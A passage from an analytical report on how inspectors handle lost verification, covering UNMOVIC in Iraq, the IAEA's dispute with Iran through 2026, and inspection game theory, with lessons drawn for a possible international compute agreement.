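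The last step does not follow. UNMOVIC had good reasons to doubt Iraq's account of where and when it destroyed the anthrax, but Iraq might have destroyed it somewhere else or at another time. UNMOVIC recognized this possibility, since it asked for proof in case the destruction had happened later than Iraq declared. Long chains of inference are also weaker than they look. Suppose that Iraq made the extra anthrax, moved it, did not bring it back and did not destroy it elsewhere, and that each of these had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before. The chance that all four were true would be

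$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41,$$

which is less than even, although every step is likely.

Blix was usually more careful about this. In January he told the Council that Iraqi officials wanted the benefit of the doubt and that UNMOVIC was not presuming that banned items existed, according to the text in The Independent. In February he said of the unaccounted-for items that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. But he also said that Iraq had to present the items if they existed and credible evidence if they did not. If Iraq had destroyed items together with their records, it might be unable to do either.

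American and British leaders took the missing proof to mean that Iraq still had weapons, and argued that it had to be disarmed, by force if necessary. They had other evidence, including satellite pictures and reports from defectors. Several governments told UNMOVIC about biological factories mounted on trucks, and there were many reports of underground plants. Inspectors found no underground facility of special interest, but UNMOVIC noted that they might have missed a hidden entrance, or that Iraq might have dismantled a plant before they came. Both were possible, but if every search that finds nothing can be explained this way, no search can count as evidence against the suspicion.

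The American and British draft of a second resolution, published by CBS News, recalled paragraph 4 and the warning of "serious consequences". France, Germany and Russia argued that the inspections were working and should continue. When it became clear that the Council would not approve the draft, its sponsors dropped it and invaded on 19 March 2003, according to the National Security Archive.

### What the nuclear inspectors found

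On 7 March, the day after UNMOVIC completed its paper, Mohamed ElBaradei presented the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* to the Council. He said that three months of inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The Agency had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites.

The Agency had also tested specific allegations. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which other governments suspected were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Agency traced the design documents and purchase records and found that the tubes fitted an old project to copy a rocket. It also compared documents about a supposed uranium deal between Iraq and Niger with genuine letters from Niger's government, and concluded that the documents were not authentic.

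The nuclear inspectors had an easier task in some ways. They had removed all known weapon-usable material in the 1990s, and much of Iraq's industry had decayed since 1998. They could look for a present programme instead of reconciling twelve-year-old stock lists. UNMOVIC's results on present activity were similar, since its inspections had detected no banned chemical or biological work from 1998 to 2002. The main difference was that UNMOVIC also had to account for old weapons.

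Neither inspectorate claimed to have finished. In January ElBaradei expected to give credible assurance "within the next few months", according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003). In March Blix said the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not weeks or years.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group, a team of about 1,500 people, to look for the weapons. It found no stockpiles. According to PBS (2004), the group concluded that Saddam "chose" not to possess militarily significant amounts between the two wars. Duelfer, a former UN inspector, had expected to find more.

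The Group concluded that Saddam wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild such weapons, and that activity which could support rebuilding grew as the sanctions eroded. It found no formal written plan, but Duelfer warned that Saddam often gave no explicit orders on sensitive matters. According to the Iraq Inquiry, British Prime Minister Tony Blair told President George W. Bush on 5 October 2004 that the report showed "a clear strategic intent" to develop the weapons. Intending to develop weapons is a different charge from possessing them, and inspectors could hardly have tested it by searching buildings.

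Saddam also had a reason to leave the matter in doubt. He told an American debriefer that the ambiguity was meant to deter Iran, against which Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. RFE/RL reports that the ambiguity left many senior Iraqi officers unsure until late 2002 whether their own country had such weapons. Saddam had an interest in presenting his decisions favourably, so his explanation needs some caution. But it fits the absence of weapons stocks, and similar reasons for keeping an enemy uncertain appear in models of deliberate ambiguity.

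### Whether Iraq's lack of cooperation justified the conclusion

Defenders of the war can point out that Iraq did break its obligations. It destroyed weapons without supervision, lied about its biological programme until 1995 and kept inspectors out for almost four years. It was still not complying fully by 2003. UNMOVIC found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile had flown 183 kilometres, 33 over the limit, and that Iraq had imported about 380 engines for it. Iraq named fewer than 132 experts from its chemical weapons programme, although UNMOVIC's files showed over 325 people in research or responsible production jobs at the main plant alone.

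But cooperation was improving. By the end of February, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections without notice, and Iraq had given prompt access in virtually all cases, according to Scoop. Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March and had destroyed 16 within days, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003). ElBaradei thought growing international pressure might explain the better cooperation, so the threat of force may have helped the inspections even though the war ended them.

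So Iraq had broken the rules, as accused, by failing to cooperate and by building a missile with too long a range. But the accusation that it still had stocks of chemical and biological weapons proved false, and the proven breaches were much weaker evidence of such stocks than they seemed.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{stock} \mid \text{gap})}{P(\text{no stock} \mid \text{gap})} = \frac{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{stock})}{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{no stock})} \times \frac{P(\text{stock})}{P(\text{no stock})}.$$

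A gap in the accounts is evidence of a hidden stock only if the gap is more likely with a hidden stock than without one. Iraq's accounts would certainly not add up if it was hiding weapons, but they would almost certainly not add up either if it had secretly destroyed both the weapons and the records. Suppose the chance of a gap was 100 per cent in the first case and 95 per cent in the second. An observer who initially thought a hidden stock was 50 per cent likely should then raise that estimate only to about 51 per cent after seeing the gap. If inspectors then had an even chance of finding part of any stock and found nothing, the estimate should fall to about 34 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a reasonable observer should have become less confident that Iraq had a hidden stock during the winter of inspections.

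Obstruction was also weaker evidence in Iraq than in North Korea, where inspectors already had samples and pictures pointing to particular sites. UNSCOM had investigated the organizations that protected Saddam because it suspected them of hiding material. Duelfer thought conflict between these organizations and the inspectors was unavoidable. A ruler in constant fear of being overthrown would have kept foreigners out of those offices whether or not they held weapons.

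Even so, Iraq's earlier lies made it reasonable in 2002 to suspect that it had kept some weapons. The mistake was to treat that suspicion as fact, and then to defend it with old breaches when new searches did not support it.

### How much the rule was to blame

The resolutions did not require anyone to conclude that missing weapons existed, and they did not cause the war by themselves. France and Russia voted for the same text as the United States and Britain but wanted inspections to continue. The American government had also claimed that older resolutions gave it a right to act, so a more careful paragraph 4 might not have stopped it. Duelfer thought Saddam might well have stayed in power without the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had nothing to do with the resolutions' wording. Most of the responsibility for the false accusation therefore lies with the governments that made it.

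But the rule made their mistake easier to make. "Material breach" could cover both an incomplete list of scientists and a hidden store of anthrax, and once the Council had found a breach of the first kind, governments could speak as if it had confirmed one of the second. The Council had no separate finding for what inspectors could not verify, unlike the IAEA's Board in North Korea's case.

The rule was more directly responsible for what happened before the war. The sanctions contributed to a collapse of Iraq's currency and impoverished its middle class, and they had no end date. By 1996 it was clear that the United States could use its seat on the Security Council to keep them in place. Iraq therefore had less and less to gain by cooperating, which helps explain why it stopped in 1998. This led to the four-year gap, which became a further reason for suspicion. Yet the sanctions also gave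 Saddam the motive to destroy the weapons in 1991 and made them harder to rebuild, so a rule with no penalty for uncertainty might have left Iraq better armed.

The Council had tried to deal with part of this problem in 1999. Resolution 1284 required UNMOVIC to define Iraq's remaining tasks precisely, which UNMOVIC understood as protection against "moving of the goalposts". Its working paper listed actions for every cluster. For the anthrax, Iraq was to hand over any remaining stocks or provide evidence of their destruction, and to explain the inconsistencies in its account. Iraq could do little of this if it had no anthrax and no records. UNMOVIC also mentioned that stronger long-term monitoring could partly make up for an old issue that proved impossible to resolve. A compute agreement could write this option into the rule, so that an operator who has lost nine days of logs can accept a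 year of closer monitoring instead of having to produce records that no longer exist.

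## Iran's lost monitoring from 2021 to 2026

Inspectors have lost the ability to monitor Iran's nuclear program in stages since 2021, whereas in Iraq UN inspectors were away for four years and then returned. Iran first ended monitoring it had accepted voluntarily, and an attack on a workshop damaged some of the cameras. In 2025 and 2026, Israel and the United States bombed plants where Iran enriched or stored uranium, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the plants hit in 2025. The IAEA's Board has found Iran non-compliant, but it based that finding on an older dispute about sites Iran had never declared.

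### The cameras from the 2015 deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, let the IAEA see more than Iran's safeguards agreement did. Inspectors could monitor the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges for enriching uranium. Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material, and these workshops held none. In January 2016 Iran also began to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally, but never brought it into force.

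The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal, including the protocol, on 23 February 2021. A compromise kept the cameras running, but Iran stored the recordings and said it would hand them over only if sanctions ended. Inspectors therefore saw none of the footage, even though the equipment worked. Signed logs at a data centre would be just as useless after a network fault if the operator held the only copy and could decide whether to release it.

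In June 2021 an attack on a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts damaged the IAEA's cameras there. Iran blamed Israel. A third party caused that loss, but Iran then refused to let inspectors restore the monitoring, even though it had agreed on 12 September to let the IAEA service its equipment. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said that Iran had broken this agreement at Karaj and that the refusal was seriously affecting the Agency's ability to restore continuity of knowledge, according to The Jerusalem Post. Iran accepted new cameras that December but continued to keep the recordings.

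In June 2022, after the Board criticized Iran over the undeclared sites, Iran asked the IAEA to remove the equipment it had installed for the deal, and the IAEA did so. In 2023, the IAEA reported that it had installed cameras that May at workshops in Isfahan that make centrifuge parts, but it did not get access to the recordings.

The IAEA therefore can't reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran has built. Inspectors can count the machines in a declared hall, but if Iran showed them 10,000, they couldn't tell without a record of the parts whether another 1,000 were somewhere else. Any recordings Iran kept might still cover much of the period up to June 2022, except the months when Karaj had no working cameras. After that, the workshops had no IAEA cameras for almost a year, so nobody can recover a record of that period. Grossi's June 2026 report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards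 Agreement*, states that the Agency could give no information on Iran's inventory of centrifuges because it had not been able to carry out verification in the workshops since February 2021.

The Board never found Iran non-compliant over any of this, mainly because Iran had accepted the cameras and the protocol voluntarily. Withdrawing from them did not breach its safeguards agreement, and inspectors could still verify the declared uranium. In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the rule on giving early design information about new plants, which the IAEA says Iran has no right to suspend on its own. But when Iran dropped the same rule years earlier, the Agency's legal adviser doubted that this alone amounted to non-compliance.

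In September 2021, Western powers dropped a planned IAEA Board resolution after Iran agreed to prolong some of the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. In November, diplomats thought the Board was unlikely to act before talks on reviving the nuclear deal resumed. A compute agreement that relied on voluntary monitoring of sites such as chip factories would have the same weakness, because a party could lawfully withdraw from the monitoring and inspectors would permanently lose their count of the chips produced.

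### The two findings of 12 June 2025

The dispute that did lead to a finding began in 2019 over traces of uranium that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, while Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). By May 2025 Grossi had concluded that he could not rule out that nuclear material remained outside safeguards.

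On 12 June 2025 the Board voted by 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution that contained two separate findings.

| | Non-compliance finding | Inability finding |
|---|---|---|
| What the Board found | Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time constitute non-compliance | The Agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion |
| Legal basis | Article XII.C of the Statute | Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which follows paragraph 19 of the model |
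| What it covers | Undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations | All nuclear material that should be under safeguards |
| Whether Iran must be at fault | Yes | No |

The 12 June finding that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material was mainly about uranium that Iran might never have declared. Neither that finding nor the other depended on the lost centrifuge cameras or on a loss of declared uranium, which inspectors could still reach. The IAEA estimates that by 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Its inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this and calculated the rest from past operating records.

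The Statute required the Board to report the non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board delayed the report to give Iran time. On the same day, Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran agreed to the IAEA's request for immediate access, and inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day Israel began its attack.

### The strikes and the Cairo agreement

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks started, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. It assessed that the strikes had affected seven declared facilities containing nuclear material and a reactor under construction. Another 13 facilities were undamaged. The IAEA did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, so it could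 not say whether the strikes had hit it.

On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency, and Iran later made any cooperation conditional on a decision by its Supreme National Security Council. A loss of monitoring caused by a third party's bombing thus became partly a refusal by Iran, since the law could also stop inspections at undamaged laboratories. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and offered to adapt the inspections to Iran's security concerns.

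In late August inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections elsewhere. Iran would report on the bombed plants and the uranium in them "at the earliest possible time", and the IAEA would continue to give notice before visiting undamaged sites. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, the two sides would review the approach to each facility at a technical level, without changing their legal rights and obligations.

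The agreement set no deadline for the report, and Iran did not submit it. Within two days the IAEA had notified Iran of 11 inspections and design checks at undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan. At first Iran allowed the IAEA to work only at the Tehran research reactor. After a reminder in October, Iran opened more of the Tehran facilities. By 11 November the IAEA had carried out 11 inspections since late August, none of them at a bombed plant.

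### The snapback of UN sanctions

When Grossi and Araghchi signed the Cairo agreement, a 30-day countdown to renewed UN sanctions had already begun. This process, known as snapback, was set out in Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal. The resolution, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), made relief from earlier sanctions depend on an IAEA report that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. Because Russia or China could veto new sanctions after a later breach, the earlier sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

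Any party to the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The sanctions then returned unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. No permanent member could use its veto to stop their return, because the veto applied only to the resolution keeping them lifted. The accusing state did not need a finding from the IAEA, let alone proof of diversion.

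Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in late August 2025, citing Iran's violations of the deal. According to Middle East Eye, they wanted Iran to give inspectors full access and return to the deal's limits, so the lost access was also part of the bargaining. Russia and China proposed a delay until 18 April 2026, but the Council rejected it by nine votes to four, with two abstentions. The old resolutions took effect again on 28 September, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports.

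The snapback worked as its designers intended, but states still had to enforce the sanctions. Russia and China do not accept that the old resolutions are back in force. In a Council debate in 2026, Britain rejected their objections and said the procedure fully complied with Resolution 2231, according to the United Nations transcript. In September 2026 both countries opposed the full return of the committee that oversees the sanctions, and Russia's envoy said Moscow would not allow anyone to reimpose them "under any circumstances", according to The National (2026). An automatic rule in a compute agreement could restore a ban on chip exports without a vote, but a government that disputed that the rule had been triggered could keep exporting.

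The snapback also gave inspectors more to verify, because the restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work. The IAEA has to check that Iran has done so, but it cannot because Iran does not let inspectors into the relevant plants.

The mechanism was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so the three governments had little time to see whether the Cairo agreement would work. Iran announced that it would suspend the agreement because of the sanctions. It still let inspectors visit some undamaged sites for several more weeks, but the sanctions did not get them into the bombed ones.

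### The second war

In a resolution on 20 November 2025, the IAEA Board asked Grossi to report on Iran's uranium stockpile, including its location and form, before each quarterly Board meeting. Russia had objected the day before that nothing in Grossi's latest report called for a resolution (Russian delegation to the IAEA, *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2025). Iran responded to the resolution by formally cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

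The IAEA warned Iran on 29 January 2026 that without reports and access it would not be able to conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material. Iran answered on 2 February that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

Four days later the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The vehicles could have been moving the uranium, or they could have been there for repairs or to strengthen the entrance. The IAEA asked to go in and check. Iran repeated its position and added that the new Isfahan plant had also been attacked. The IAEA then offered to start by examining the plant's design information at another location, such as the offices of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran.

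On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA again stopped its inspections. By April the attacks had damaged the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. A strike in March had severely damaged a heavy-water plant.

Inspectors returned to Bushehr for three days in early June. Later that month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that the United States broke the memorandum three weeks later and resumed its attacks. By September the Agency had gone another three months without access to any Iranian nuclear facility.

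### The uranium that inspectors cannot locate

Most of the concern is about the 440.9 kilograms. If all of it were enriched to the full 60 per cent, it would contain

$$440.9 \times 0.60 \approx 265\ \text{kg of uranium-235},$$

or more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Under the Agency's own goal, inspectors should verify such material every month. By the Board's meeting in November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months.

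For the 2025 safeguards report, Grossi drew no conclusion about the declared material in Iran that the Agency could not verify, including this uranium. He was describing the limits of what inspectors knew, without accusing Iran of moving any material.

The uranium still exists in some form, so inspectors could in principle weigh it again, but the bombing may have made the result inconclusive. If they eventually recovered 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, the missing 40.9 would contain almost 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about one significant quantity. Inspectors might never find out whether it lay scattered in a collapsed tunnel or someone had taken it away before or after the strikes.

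The older loss of the centrifuge count makes this worse, since raising uranium from 60 per cent to the 90 per cent typical of weapons takes little further work. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, using the formula

$$P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where $P$, $W$ and $F$ are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and each $x$ is the corresponding share of uranium-235. To make 27.8 kilograms at 90 per cent, which contains one significant quantity, a plant could feed in 48.6 kilograms at 60 per cent and leave 20.8 kilograms at 20 per cent. That takes about 62 units. If an advanced centrifuge performs roughly 5 units a year, 170 of them could finish in about four weeks. An uncertainty of 1,000 machines in Iran's total would therefore matter a great deal. Taken separately, each gap might be tolerable, but a hidden plant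 needs both uranium and centrifuges, and inspectors have lost track of both.

### What the Board decided in June 2026

On 10 June 2026 the Board adopted another resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (*Arms Control Today*, 2026) describes it as a finding of non-compliance resulting from Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites and report on its material. The Congressional Research Service describes the resolution differently. If the article were right, the Board would have treated lost access as a new violation.

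The text does not support this. In the second operative paragraph of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which has the same title as Grossi's report of that month, the Board "recalls" that Iran's failures over the undeclared locations constitute non-compliance. For the details, it refers to Grossi's report of May 2025, written before the first strikes. The Board had "found" non-compliance in 2025 and made no new finding in 2026.

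In the next paragraph, the Board "deeply regrets Iran's continued failure to remedy its non-compliance". The Board says this failure includes Iran's refusal to provide the information and access needed to verify declared material. In the paragraph after that, the Board "further reiterates" that the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. The Board then calls it "essential and urgent" that Iran provide complete information on its material and let inspectors verify it.

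So the Board treated the lost access as part of the old violation. It also repeated the inability finding and ordered Iran to restore access, neither of which requires a new breach. The sponsors later described the June resolution as "recalling" the 2025 finding, in a statement published by the UK government.

The Board made no separate finding that Iran was non-compliant for refusing to let inspectors weigh declared uranium. It had made express findings about North Korea, which it found non-compliant in 1993 for refusing access and in 1994 found to be widening its non-compliance. Still, the Board arguably widened Iran's old violation, its silence about undeclared sites, by using the word "including" to make the refusal part of Iran's failure to remedy it. The refusal is not obviously part of that failure, since the two obligations are different and concern different places. According to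 the UK government, the sponsors had told the Board that Iran was "further deepening its non-compliance". The Board also noted Grossi's view that the lack of access was a matter "of compliance".

None of the sponsors has explained the choice publicly, but the old finding had the obvious advantage of resting on events before the first strike. They could pursue it without deciding whether the war excused Iran's later refusals. A new finding would have required the Board to decide that question, and one of the sponsors, the United States, had carried out some of the strikes.

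Treating the undeclared sites and the unverified declared uranium together gives Iran less reason to open its plants, because it would still be non-compliant over the sites even if it let inspectors verify all its declared uranium. The finding that inspectors are unable to verify has a similar weakness. The Board used almost the same words in June 2026 as a year earlier, even though inspectors could by then no longer account for over 400 kilograms of uranium they had previously verified. A compute agreement should state which sites and periods inspectors cannot verify, so that a government can see which gaps it would close by cooperating.

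### The report to the Security Council

The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. It had held five meetings without doing so, including the one at which it made the finding. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The number of opponents has stayed at three in every vote since June 2025, while some members that had abstained earlier moved to support. Board membership also changes each year, so the rise in support may partly reflect new members.

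The sponsors said the new resolution had "one narrow purpose", to carry out the Board's duty under the Statute to report a finding of non-compliance. The Board asked Grossi to report "this resolution and the previously adopted resolutions" to the Council (Reuters report, quoted in Al-Monitor, 2026). The same report treats the refused access as a separate standoff.

That standoff nevertheless reached the Security Council along with the finding. According to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), the Board also expressed concern that inspectors could not verify declared material, and asked Grossi to send his latest report to New York. It again called on Iran to show that its declarations were complete and correct and that it had diverted no material. The article mentions non-compliance findings from June 2025 and June 2026, but the 2026 text only restated the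 earlier finding.

Lost access was probably why the referral came when it did, but it was not the legal ground. The sponsors complained that Iran had responded to the June resolution by preventing all inspections, and concluded that more time was unlikely to help. The Board had held back its earlier finding and used it once Iran would not restore access. This approach gives the Board flexibility, but Iran can fairly complain that it could not tell from the original finding what would lead to a referral.

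### Whether the attacks excuse Iran

On the day of the vote, Najafi (2026) gave the fullest version of Iran's defence in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. He argued that no state could admit inspectors while it was under attack, and that Iran was not responsible for circumstances that others had created. The IAEA had withdrawn its own staff because they were not safe. He blamed the loss of continuity of knowledge directly on the war.

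Najafi relied on two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 61 allows a party to end or withdraw from a treaty when something indispensable for carrying it out has been permanently lost, but only to suspend it if the impossibility is temporary. Article 62 covers an unforeseen change in circumstances that were an essential basis of the parties' consent, if the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Lawyers generally read both narrowly. A bombed plant might partly fit Article 61, since inspectors cannot use a destroyed entrance. It is harder to see how either article would excuse Iran from sending a report.

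Whether performance was impossible depends on what the Agency asked for.

| What the IAEA wanted | How far the war explains why Iran did not provide it |
|---|---|
| Entry to the bombed plants | Largely during the fighting, and less clearly between attacks, when damage and the threat of new strikes remained |
| Entry to undamaged facilities | Largely during the fighting, but Iran allowed visits to several of them in autumn 2025 |
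| A report on the uranium and the damaged plants | Hardly at all as a physical matter, though the information could help an attacker |
| Design information for the new Isfahan plant | Hardly at all as a physical matter, since the IAEA offered to examine it in Tehran, but with the same security risk |

Iran's strongest argument is the security risk. It would have to tell an international body where its uranium was while two states were threatening to bomb it, and governments can leak or steal such information. In its November 2026 letter to the IAEA, Iran expressed concern about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Its 2 February warning of continuing threats was also accurate, since the second round of attacks came 26 days later. An AI agreement would face the same problem, because an enemy could use a register of chip locations as a list of targets.

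But the risk is a better reason to protect the information than to withhold it altogether. The Cairo agreement could have served as the alternative arrangement that the model agreement requires in unusual circumstances, but Iran cancelled it three months before the second war. Najafi did not invoke the clause on unusual circumstances. He told the Board that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 law.

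The Western governments accept that danger interrupted the inspections. In a June 2026 statement published by the UK government, they say that Iran can host inspectors when it wants to, as it did at Bushehr. They add in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that, according to the IAEA, no current technical or nuclear-safety reason keeps inspectors out. This only partly answers the concern about danger, because Bushehr is an undamaged power station running on Russian fuel, and a visit there does not show that the Isfahan tunnels are safe. The absence of a technical obstacle also does not rule out an imminent attack on the site.

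Grossi has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but insists that Iran may not suspend its agreement under any circumstances. This is probably too strong as a statement of general treaty law, since impossibility can sometimes suspend an obligation. His position is a sounder objection to Iran's July 2025 law, which made all cooperation, even at undamaged sites, depend on a political decision.

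Najafi also argued that the Board may find non-compliance only on credible evidence of a breach, and that the Agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram". However, the 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material, not diversion. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks. That can be true only of Iran's later refusals, because the failures in the finding occurred between 2019 and May 2025, before the attacks.

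Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicizing a technical matter. The legal objection is weak, because the Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds. The objection about politics is stronger, because a country that had bombed the plants was among those asking the Board to hold Iran responsible for the lack of access to them. A compute agreement could reduce this problem by barring a state from voting on a loss of verifiability that its own attack caused.

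### Responses from both sides up to November 2026

Pressure on Iran has often been followed by less access. Iran had the cameras removed after the Board's criticism in 2022, announced that it was suspending the Cairo agreement over the snapback, and cancelled the agreement after the November 2025 resolution. But restraint did not restore access. Western powers dropped their resolution in September 2021, but Iran still refused access to Karaj that month. The Board's repeated delays in reporting Iran to the Security Council did not get inspectors into the bombed plants. The attacks interrupted diplomacy, so nobody can tell from this case alone how Iran would have responded to patience or pressure if the attacks had not happened.

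After the referral, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. This condition partly fits Iran's defence, because an agreement might end the threat of attack. It also means Iran is using access as a bargaining chip, as North Korea did with its fuel rods. Inspectors visited Bushehr again from 12 to 15 September.

Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that Iran was legally obligated to grant access. According to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions.

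In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran promised to resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed. The IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back. These might start with a confidential report or a visit to one undamaged plant, either of which would reduce the uncertainty without Iran having to open everything at once.

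When the Board met again on 19 November, Grossi told it that Bushehr was the only place in Iran that inspectors had visited in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They had still not seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel network there, but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains any uranium.

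## What models of inspection say about deterrence and false accusation

Iran's case alone cannot show how a penalty for lost access would change how states in general behave. Game theorists have worked on that question since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies. An inspection game is a mathematical model with two players, an inspector who wants to deter or catch violations and an inspected party that may gain by committing them. The results depend on assumed numbers, but the models show which numbers matter and in which direction each one changes the results.

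### Random checks and advance commitment

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with tickets on Munich's public transport. A passenger who doesn't buy one saves the fare but risks a fine. If the fare is €3 and the fine €60, dodging saves money on average unless inspectors check at least 3/60, or 5 per cent, of trips. The checks must also be unpredictable. Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, and Avenhaus thinks one reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognized them in time. Some passengers without a ticket have bought a monthly one but left it at home, which puts them in much the same position as an honest operator whose monitors failed.

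*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends a game in which the mathematician Melvin Dresher added time to the problem. The inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the inspected party can count the visits. If there are two periods and one visit, and the penalty for getting caught cheating is as large as the gain from getting away with it, the inspector does best to visit in the first period with probability one third and otherwise in the second. An even chance would be too high, because a party that has seen the only visit knows it can cheat safely afterwards. An operator whose monitors are off also knows it can cheat safely, at least until someone repairs them.

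In 1966, Michael Maschler changed the order of play by letting the inspector commit to a random schedule in advance. In von Stengel's version, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as the inspector has visits left, whereas without the commitment it would sometimes cheat. Game theorists call this commitment inspector leadership, and it becomes more important once inspectors can make mistakes.

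### Missed violations and false alarms

Inspectors seldom see a violation directly. They see a measurement that looks more or less suspicious, and have to decide how suspicious it must be before they raise an alarm. Suppose they compare a data centre's power draw with its declared workload. At an honest site the discrepancy averages zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. At a cheating site it averages three units, with the same spread. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the choice of threshold gives these results:

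| Discrepancy that triggers an alarm | Honest sites falsely accused | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 units | 2.3% | 16% |
| 2.5 units | 0.6% | 31% |
| 3 units | 0.13% | 50% |

No threshold improves both columns. Only a better measurement can do that, by reducing the spread or making violations more visible.

Avenhaus works out how many misses an agreement can afford. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a false alarm and $\beta$ the probability of missing a violation. A party gains $G$ if it cheats unnoticed, loses $S$ if inspectors catch it, and loses a smaller amount $A$ if they accuse it falsely. Honesty then costs $\alpha A$ on average, while cheating brings in $\beta G - (1-\beta)S$. The party complies if

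$$\beta \le \frac{S - \alpha A}{S + G}.$$

False alarms make this condition harder to meet, because a party that may be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating. The size of the gain usually matters more. With $S = 100$, $A = 50$ and $G = 100$, inspectors can miss almost half of all violations, so they can set the threshold at about 3 units and falsely accuse about one honest site in 700. If a forbidden model were worth 900 to the party, inspectors could miss only about 10 per cent of violations. They would have to lower the threshold to about 1.7 units, and would then falsely accuse one honest site in 23. Unless the penalty rises with the gain, a larger gain from cheating therefore exposes honest parties to more false accusations.

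A real cheater would also choose the way of cheating that the measurement is worst at detecting. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) allow for this by treating inspection as an extension of ordinary statistical testing. Their method, as described in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), is to fix a false-alarm probability and find the test that misses the fewest violations when the inspected party picks the one that is hardest to detect. They then choose the best false-alarm probability.

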